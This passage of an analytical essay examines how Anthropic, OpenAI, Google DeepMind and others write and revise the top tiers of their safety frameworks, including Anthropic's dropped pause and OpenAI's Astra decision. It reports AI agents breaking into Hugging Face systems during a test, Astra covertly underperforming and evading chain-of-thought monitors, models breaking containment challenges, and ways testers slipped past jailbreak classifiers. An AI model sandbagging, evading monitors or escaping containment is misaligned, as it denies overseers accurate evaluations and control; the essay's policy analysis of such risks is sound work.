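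The second part of the argument is sound, but the first addresses only how many people could steal the model's weights, not what a thief might do with them. A single employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared.

A less charitable explanation, given the timing, is that Anthropic relaxed the standard because it would soon have to meet it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". He did not mention the footnote specifically, but it fits his description.

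Karnofsky recalls two views of ASL-3 security among the staff. The new footnote adopted the less demanding one, and he considers the stricter one unrealistic, which lends this reading some support. Anthropic's published reason was that the threat did not warrant the protection, and it did not mention feasibility. The protection could have been both unwarranted and infeasible. But if part of the company had been aiming at a standard it could not reach, Anthropic would have informed readers better by saying so in the changelog.

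### The threshold decisions for Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Once ASL-3 was in place, Anthropic turned to the thresholds above it. Under its 2025 policy, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold, and apply stricter safeguards, unless it could show otherwise. This meant identifying the most likely routes to harm and finding strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to test versions without safety training, since refusals could hide an ability, and forecast how results might change before the next assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model was below the threshold.

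The difficult threshold was AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who worked only remotely. The company could have continued past it with ASL-3 security, which was already in operation, and an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) to an acceptable level.

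On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had made the same point about the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. When it launched that model, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it now published the one for Opus 4.6.

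This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, because Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required without waiting to settle whether the model had crossed it. But the decision also exposed a weakness in the rule, which attached different consequences to "difficult to rule out" and "unable to rule out" and left only Anthropic to decide when one had become the other. The stakes would be higher at the next thresholds, because a positive finding there would bring into force ASL-4 safeguards that Anthropic had not yet written.

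Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold, set at about the level of the old AI R&D-5. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that the company also dropped its commitment to the affirmative case. Sabotage became a separate category, and Anthropic promised to report regularly on its models' capabilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk. Much of the analysis may therefore continue, but Anthropic is not obliged at any threshold to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

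### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main feature is a table that lists, for each dangerous capability, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two capabilities that had required ASL-4 show how much these differ.

| Capability | 2025 policy | Anthropic's own plan, 2026 | Recommendation to the industry, 2026 |
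|---|---|---|---|
| Helping expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 deployment and security standards, both unwritten | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses; proposals to policymakers for detecting and responding to specific threats | A strong argument that well-resourced groups cannot reliably jailbreak the model or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights; security roughly at SL4 |
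| Doubling the pace of AI progress | At least the unwritten ASL-4 security standard, and probably an affirmative case | Ambitious security research, AI analysis of records from all critical development work, alignment assessments, better internal searches for jailbreaks, and risk reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves; security roughly at SL4 |

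The last column again covers sophisticated insiders. At the highest threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers, but it does not promise to have such controls itself.

The security recommendation is also hard to reconcile with RAND's scale. Anthropic wants assurance that even groups backed by leading states will not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, yet it suggests SL4 rather than SL5, the level RAND designed for the most determined state attacks. Anthropic partly explains the gap by noting that developers need to defend only against attackers outside a credible safety regime. SL4 might be enough if the leading states joined such a regime, but otherwise the outcome Anthropic describes would seem to need SL5.

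Anthropic also stopped listing controls for future models, an approach it now considers "overly rigid". It prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. It acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good argument. To address this, it proposes that third parties, ideally with government backing, judge the arguments.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had left too much doubt about whether models had crossed its thresholds for it to make a convincing public case that the models were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the requirements at the higher levels were very hard for one company to meet alone, and here Anthropic quoted RAND's assessment that SL5 was not currently possible.

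Only the third reason concerns the safeguards, and alone it would not justify dropping the promise to pause, because the 2023 policy already called for a pause if Anthropic could not build the safeguards it needed. The other two reasons explain why Anthropic no longer favored pausing. It believed that a pause would not persuade governments or competitors, and that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

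Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he saw the revision mainly as the correction of a design flaw, and that neither a high level of current risk nor recent disappointment about regulation had prompted it. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years, and he did not want the company committed in advance to stopping if they did. He expected that, in the political environment of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its competitors gained. He did not rule out that a pause might one day be right, but he doubted that anyone could specify the circumstances beforehand.

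Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but rejected the idea because it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Since nobody outside the company knew what ASL-4 would contain, Anthropic could have filled it with measures it already had and announced that it was ready. The policy would still have contained the thresholds, the tiers and the promise to pause, and readers would have found it much harder to see that anything had changed.

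Anthropic could also have kept the old policy until a model crossed a threshold, and then invoked the policy's exemption for cases where competitors were behaving recklessly. Karnofsky did not think this was obviously wrong. But staff would have been working from two incompatible plans, one of them unachievable, and he feared that other companies would learn from a last-minute exemption that they could scrap inconvenient commitments.

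Anthropic kept a conditional version of the pause. If it has, or will imminently have, a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If all its competitors with such models can also make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its safety measures are at least as good as theirs. In the more likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic does not promise to delay. Karnofsky regards these commitments as a signal of intentions and thinks that both their benefits and their downsides are small.

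### The charge of a broken promise

Williams and Freund, Mowshowitz, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, agreed more in their replies to version 3.0 than their tone suggests. All of them preferred an open retreat to a promise Anthropic would not keep, but they disagreed about what the company owed people who had relied on the earlier text.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but grew more favourable. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because such a release would no longer attract the same scrutiny. Losing the pause worried them less than it worried others, since they had never thought a pause likely. They described the main change as a shift from starting with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if competitors did not follow, to starting with weaker ones. Anthropic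 now strengthens these if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

They also argued that if, as Anthropic says, the real obstacle is that no developer can act alone, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation than it is. They added that it could easily have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

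Mowshowitz considered the change a broken promise, and he thought admitting it in advance did not make up for it. People had made career decisions and moderated their criticism on the understanding that Anthropic would stop if it could not meet its own conditions. He concluded that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He argued that those who make promises they are bound to break should lose trust, even when breaking them is the right decision. He did not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it had once promised to.

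Habryka took a similar position and gave more evidence of what employees had told people. He reported that they had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some told him that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it fell short. He thought the aim absurd at the time and expected Anthropic to change the ASL-4 requirement before it had to meet it. He considered the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he believed the company should still answer for having made it.

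He also cited a written exchange. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that anyone who thought so could not have read it, and quoted the commitment to pause, which the 2023 document printed in bold. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only been explaining where the policy's lines were, and had never claimed that they would not move. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka compared this to a website that tells a worried user its privacy policy forbids it to share private messages, then amends the policy and shares them. The website's first statement was accurate, but it still misled the user.

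Anthropic said its 2023 policy would "evolve over time" and set out a procedure for changing it that required the board's approval. Karnofsky stresses that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment to pause and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He had expected large changes from the beginning, as with other new projects he had worked on.

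The 2023 text clearly allows Anthropic to revise the policy, but gives less support for a revision of this kind. Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a tier or slightly modifying its tests. It could imagine loosening the policy substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In a statement prepared for the British government that autumn, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. A reader of these documents would have expected Anthropic to adjust the conditions for a pause, but would have had little warning that it might remove the pause for ordinary competitive reasons.

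The second version made the warning clearer. According to Williams and Freund, it expanded the exemption from that extreme emergency to any case in which another developer was passing or about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so endangering the world. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Anyone who read the footnote after October 2024 knew that the pause was conditional. Mowshowitz replies that this was still a provision for emergencies, triggered by someone else's recklessness, while version 3.0 lets Anthropic reach a dangerous threshold first. That is largely right, although Anthropic's commitment to delay if it has a clear lead limits how far ahead it could go.

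So the accusation is justified by the impression Anthropic gave, but less so by the wording of its policy. The company had the right to change its rules and announced the change openly. But it had benefited from employees who treated the rules as fixed when they talked to critics, and it did little to correct them. The unwritten upper tiers made this easier. Nobody could check whether ASL-4 was feasible before its requirements were written, so an employee could sincerely promise that Anthropic would meet them or stop.

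### Later versions

Anthropic had amended the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy, the power to request outside review of its risk reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

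Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, describes the upper thresholds much more precisely than version 3.0 did in February. For weapons, version 3.0 referred to a model that could "significantly help" a capable team. To meet the threshold in version 3.4, a model must be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This looks like a higher bar, since a model can help a team considerably without replacing its best scientist.

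There are now two ways to meet the AI research threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities start to advance twice as fast and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

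Anthropic made the thresholds more precise but not the safeguards. Its recommendations to the industry for these two capabilities are almost word for word the same as February's, including "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Three years after first sketching ASL-4, Anthropic had still not specified the protection, although it could describe in some detail the models that would need it.

Except where Anthropic has promised to delay, any pause now depends on its own judgement. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading developer will unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to cite its competitors as a reason to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and the pause significantly hurts the company.

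## The higher tiers of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Before Anthropic had declared any model over the thresholds that pointed to ASL-4, it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI retained a similar promise. In August 2026 it had to decide what that promise required, because its Astra model was approaching a tier whose controls it had never written down.

### OpenAI's Critical tier as written

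OpenAI assessed Astra under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets a Critical threshold for each. A model is Critical for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. One test for self-improvement is whether a model delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

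OpenAI wrote almost the same instruction beside all three Critical thresholds: it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". The same table refers to an appendix of example safeguards for High, the tier below, but not for Critical. A commentator who complained in 2025 that OpenAI had not specified its responses was therefore right about the safeguards, but promising to halt development until they are specified is a much stronger commitment than only leaving them unspecified. Anthropic's 2023 policy worked in a similar way.

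The strength of this commitment depends on details that OpenAI left open. The halt lasts until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which it can do by writing them down, though they must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

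It is also unclear when the halt begins. The table applies the halt to a model that reaches the threshold. Elsewhere OpenAI wrote that models it forecasts to reach Critical also need "extreme caution" and extra safeguards during development. This duty is weaker but covers more models. Under an exemption, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not cite this exemption when it declared Astra Critical.

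OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, which would have been the natural time to specify the missing safeguards.

### Astra in August 2026

In an accident that summer, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI suspended research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release.

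On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattack, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, and let the rest continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

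OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the fullest account of which work stopped and which continued. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued so that staff could study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. Some Astra training already met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of other Astra workloads were still waiting. OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first.

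Much of the engineering went into monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems that examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. A model could therefore keep acting for about an hour before anyone stopped it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

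On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September it announced both that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release. It released the model two days later.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own text

In OpenAI's defense, Astra officially reached Critical only on 1 September. By then the company had decided which safeguards it needed and had built them, so it had no remaining reason to halt. It had also acted on suspicion three weeks earlier, at considerable cost. The framework encourages this, since staff are supposed to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

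But on this reading the halt had no duration. The framework sets no deadline for the formal finding, so a developer could always avoid a halt by delaying the finding until the safeguards were ready. If the halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer say that Astra was below the threshold, the company did not comply, because it continued some training and testing of the model. The second reading is closer to what most people would expect "halt" to mean. But it might have been the worse policy, since OpenAI learned about Astra's behaviour from the smaller runs it allowed.

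There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the finding on purpose. The evidence for Critical was strong but mixed, and the company chose the stricter label. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave Astra a goal and research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

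The threshold also caused less of the slowdown than the dates suggest. OpenAI attributes the two-week stop in training to the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the slower pace by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That is a broader reason than any threshold in the table. If Astra had reached the same scores without the break-in, the framework might have produced a smaller response. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

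OpenAI published lists of measures but no general Critical standard that someone could check the next model against. It had expected to update its framework first, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it, and two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the old thresholds. The nearest thing to a specification is an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the decision to release. OpenAI published a summary and withheld details that might help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders therefore know which kinds of safeguard OpenAI chose and not what it would have considered too weak.

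### How well the Astra safeguards worked

OpenAI said the safeguards "must robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or to attack hardened targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. Both requirements specify outcomes, so the safeguards have to be judged by how close they came to achieving them.

OpenAI made clear progress against attackers. On a fixed set of prompts designed to jailbreak earlier models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 percent, both without the released product's filters. Four outside companies tested Astra with the filters on and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see at which stage an attempt had failed, which ordinary users cannot. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks in its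 own searches, where it could use the model's reasoning and the company's internal policies, and it added defences against them. It accepts that any model of this type probably has some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find. That is a sensible aim, though it falls somewhat short of robust prevention.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test for misbehaviour by the model itself, pairing the hardest ExploitGym tasks with a tempting target in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the target in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

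OpenAI had reason to be cautious because much of its monitoring depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their scores from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. It then told them to avoid detection too. A monitor that read only the chain of thought had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors, but it caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. In a programming test, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures, and the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system, which also sees what the model does, caught 2.1 percent. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

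This matters especially for the tiers because developers test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold. A model that can hide its ability could be placed below a threshold it has in fact crossed. OpenAI saw Astra hide its ability only when instructed to. In another, more reassuring experiment, Astra had to solve difficult mathematics in secret while writing software, and a monitor that could see everything always detected it. Long, complicated scheming therefore still seems to leave traces, though simpler deception may not.

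The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured two abilities that could help a model evade monitors. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that AISI rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it warned that the model might have seen some of the mathematics problems before.

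The requirement also covers containment. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges built around software like that used in its own systems, such as programs that control what data may leave a network. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI notes that it does not rely on any of these components alone, because it has further barriers behind them. Still, the tenfold increase from one model to the next suggests that a list of barriers adequate for Astra may not be adequate for long.

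The monitoring of outside customers also has gaps. It runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes. For some OpenAI API requests, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation, because it cannot link one request to the next.

OpenAI provides less information to assess on the security of the weights. It lists access controls, limits on outgoing data, and theft detection, but gives no figures and doesn't say which class of attacker these measures should stop. Readers cannot tell from the system card whether Astra's weights are at RAND's SL3 or SL4.

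OpenAI's decision that these safeguards were sufficient is defensible if the standard is a large reduction in risk. It is harder to defend if the safeguards must detect misbehaviour that the model is trying to hide, because the company's own tests show that some of them would fail to do so. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" allows either standard.

### The thresholds OpenAI has not reached

The halt is still the only written response to a Critical model in biology or self-improvement. In biology, OpenAI has begun preparing earlier than it seems to have done for cyberattack. It is developing four detailed scenarios and considering a growing list of safeguards, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. It has introduced three tests for the Critical level and kept an old one. Astra fell below the provisional threshold on all four. OpenAI found those thresholds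 hard to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and does not consider it High in self-improvement.

OpenAI's later statements suggest that it is moving towards a different kind of rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practices. A duty to document each run would apply whether or not anyone had declared the model Critical, which would remove the problem of when the halt begins. The system would also rely mainly on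 an argument that OpenAI does not yet expect to be fully rigorous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, likewise arranges safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse once the public does.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND's scale instead of writing its own. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommended SL2 for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, cyberattack or harmful manipulation. It recommended SL3 for a model that had substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of a Google research team, but it did not recommend SL5 for any model.

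Google DeepMind asks for the strongest security where a thief could use the model to build more capable ones, and for much weaker security where the danger is its use for weapons. One reason is that the people it expects to misuse a model for weapons or simple cyberattacks mostly lack the skill to steal it. This does not account for the possibility that a more skilled thief might publish the weights.

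The company has since partly closed that gap. Version 3.1, in force since 17 April 2026, raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. The new standard combines RAND's SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These are broadly the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3, so the new standard covers a good part of the difference between the two levels but does not require the company to meet SL3.

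The commentary says that the company "commits to" the higher standard, but Google DeepMind (2025) called the pairings "recommendations" when it introduced them in February of that year, and the current framework still does. Google DeepMind also argued at the time that one developer's security does much less good if the others do not match it, and called for common standards across the industry. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later, but Google DeepMind had less to retract because it had presented the levels as recommendations from the start.

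Google DeepMind adopted the principles behind RAND's security levels but not the lists of controls. It is therefore not obliged to have controls in place that nobody can yet implement, such as the audit of all hardware source code at SL4, but outsiders have no list to check it against.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring as a first defence against a model that uses deceptive reasoning to undermine human control. It said monitoring would probably not remain sufficient if models became much better at such reasoning, and that it was researching what else might work. It named no substitute, so it had described the higher level of this danger but had no control for it. Eighteen months later, the Astra results showed part of this weakness of monitoring in a released model, at least when testers asked for it.

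Google DeepMind (2025) describes safety and security measures that the company applies as a normal part of development, before a model reaches a critical level. Its "tracked" levels formalise part of this practice. This approach makes it less important to determine exactly when a model has crossed a threshold, which caused OpenAI much difficulty.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Several of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 handle the top tier differently. METR's comparison is still useful for seeing the range of approaches, but it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and predates the 2026 rewrite.

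Meta's framework, published in February 2025, defines its highest tier partly by the failure of safeguards. A model is at critical risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk. Meta would then stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts, and protect the model from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta therefore never has to list controls that would make the risk at this tier manageable, because a model enters the tier only when the controls have fallen short. The "technically feasible" condition means Meta does not have to use protections against theft that are still at the research stage, and "commercially practicable" also excuses it from some that already exist.

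Microsoft promised in the same month to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, until its methods improved enough to do so. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its critical thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but that rule does not stop it from training such a model or using it in research, the kind of use during which the Hugging Face break-in happened.

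### Five ways to write a top tier

Most frameworks combine several of the approaches below, sometimes in one sentence.

| Approach | Examples | If the protection does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Names a research-stage control | RAND's SL5; Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 | The missing item is identifiable, but RAND binds nobody and Anthropic offered its list as a guess |
| States an outcome only | OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"; Google DeepMind's use of RAND's principles | The developer judges whether other measures come close enough |
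| Leaves the tier undefined | OpenAI's Critical standard; Anthropic's ASL-4 | The developer has to write the standard, possibly in a hurry |
| Recommends it for the whole industry | Anthropic since February 2026; Google DeepMind's security levels | The developer may continue without it |
| Halts by default | OpenAI at Critical; Meta; Microsoft | Development stops until the developer decides that it has dealt with the risk |

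How much a halt constrains a company depends on the condition for ending it, even though a halt looks like the strictest of these. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each decide when to end their own halt, based on an outcome they worded themselves. If OpenAI had named even one measurable control in 2025, such as the share of hidden misbehaviour its monitors must catch, it would have had to meet that figure or publicly change it before releasing Astra.

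## Whether a control out of reach sets a direction

The case for putting research-stage controls in an upper tier starts from the fact that some protections take years to build, so a developer that waits until it needs one will not have it. Companies seldom start such work unprompted. In his proposal for IFP, an American think tank, Nevo argues that they bear only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with a model, and that a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage. Someone therefore has to state the need early, and an upper tier seems a sensible place to do it because the developer's staff, its suppliers and governments can all see it there. If all of this is right, listing a control before anyone can build it makes the control available sooner. The usual precedent is the American car-emission rules, which set limits that manufacturers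 could not yet meet.

Honesty is another argument for listing controls that cannot yet be implemented, even if listing them never leads to any work. People read the top tier of a framework as the developer's view of what the most dangerous models need, so a developer that lists only measures it can already take implies that those measures are enough. For example, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework went no higher than SL4 for fully automated AI research, the main case for which Thiergart and colleagues want SL5.

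### How early the work has to start

The claim about lead times is the best supported part of the case, and it is why the SL5 draft starts with buildings and chips. Designers have to plan a secure building's shielding against stray radio signals before construction, and a developer cannot influence a chip once its design is settled. Nevo writes that if American security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to protect them. He thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without government support, and he expects full-scale sites to need tens of billions of dollars.

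Listing a control now may not be enough to have it ready in time, though. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that by early 2027 its systems could plausibly fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. If both dates are right, SL5 will arrive at least a year after the models it is mainly for.

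This weakens the case for assigning scarce security staff to SL5 in 2026 when they could be fixing things that will matter in 2027, but it doesn't refute the lead-time argument. A protection that arrives late still covers every later model, and the delay suggests somebody should have asked for it sooner.

### Who changed their plans

Security engineers have moved towards SL5 since RAND described it in 2024, as we would expect if naming a control sets a direction. The Task Force had around 40 people in May 2025, according to the talk *Security*. By March 2026 its technical side alone had about 100, including engineers from the leading AI companies and data-centre operators. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the work, is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI developers, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

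Anthropic offers the most detailed example of a developer responding to controls that are out of reach. In early 2026 it set itself the goal of starting "moonshot" security projects, and by April it had chosen two: a mock research environment under extreme security, and a way to prove that a given output came from a given set of model weights. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, the company postponed it to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

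In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under those conditions, run real workloads in them to see how much the conditions reduced productivity, and looked into the systems that would take longest to change. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little effort into the matching physical security, so this is well short of SL5. Still, within six months Anthropic went from doubting isolated networks to preparing to use a version of them. Its view changed because it tested them, which it probably would not have done if nobody had described the goal.

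Chip makers' record is harder to interpret. Some sit on the Task Force's executive track, along with government representatives, so they have heard the request, but this doesn't mean any of them has changed a design. A change that began in 2025 might not appear in a product for years.

A demonstrated danger seems to have done more to move the US government in 2026 than three years of published tiers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a White House that had come to office promising to free AI from government constraints and, 15 months later, was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. It changed its mind because of a new class of models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, that could find security flaws with extraordinary speed. An executive order on 2 June set up a voluntary framework for federal agencies to work with the developers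 of such models, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

Even where the response is clear, a company's framework may not have caused it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* who was familiar with AI security wrote that work outside the companies on defences against states was prompted mostly by RAND's report and by essays predicting that governments would take over sensitive AI development. The commenter had never heard anyone give Anthropic's policy as a reason. The draft standard fits that account, since it takes both its name and its definition of the attacker from RAND, whose list is not binding on anyone. The evidence therefore supports describing unreachable controls publicly and in detail more than it supports making them a condition that a developer has promised to meet.

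### Jailbreak resistance under ASL-3

Karnofsky's account of three efforts at Anthropic is the best evidence that a stated requirement can produce work inside a company. He counts only one of them, resistance to jailbreaks, as a partial success. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of protection on the topics it guards most closely without something very like its policy.

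The main tool is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read conversations with the model and block dangerous content. Researchers prioritized them largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Karnofsky puts at least as much weight on what happened elsewhere in the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests had set off the filters, decide on exemption requests, and make sure that partners offering the model elsewhere ran the same protections. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. A publicly declared goal gave the officer in charge of the policy a reason to insist that they do this work.

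Anthropic's first system, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It raised computing costs by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, which made it hard to use widely. Testers later found two ways around it. They could scatter the pieces of a dangerous question through something innocent, such as a computer program, and have the model put them back together. They could also get the model to answer in riddles and code words that looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

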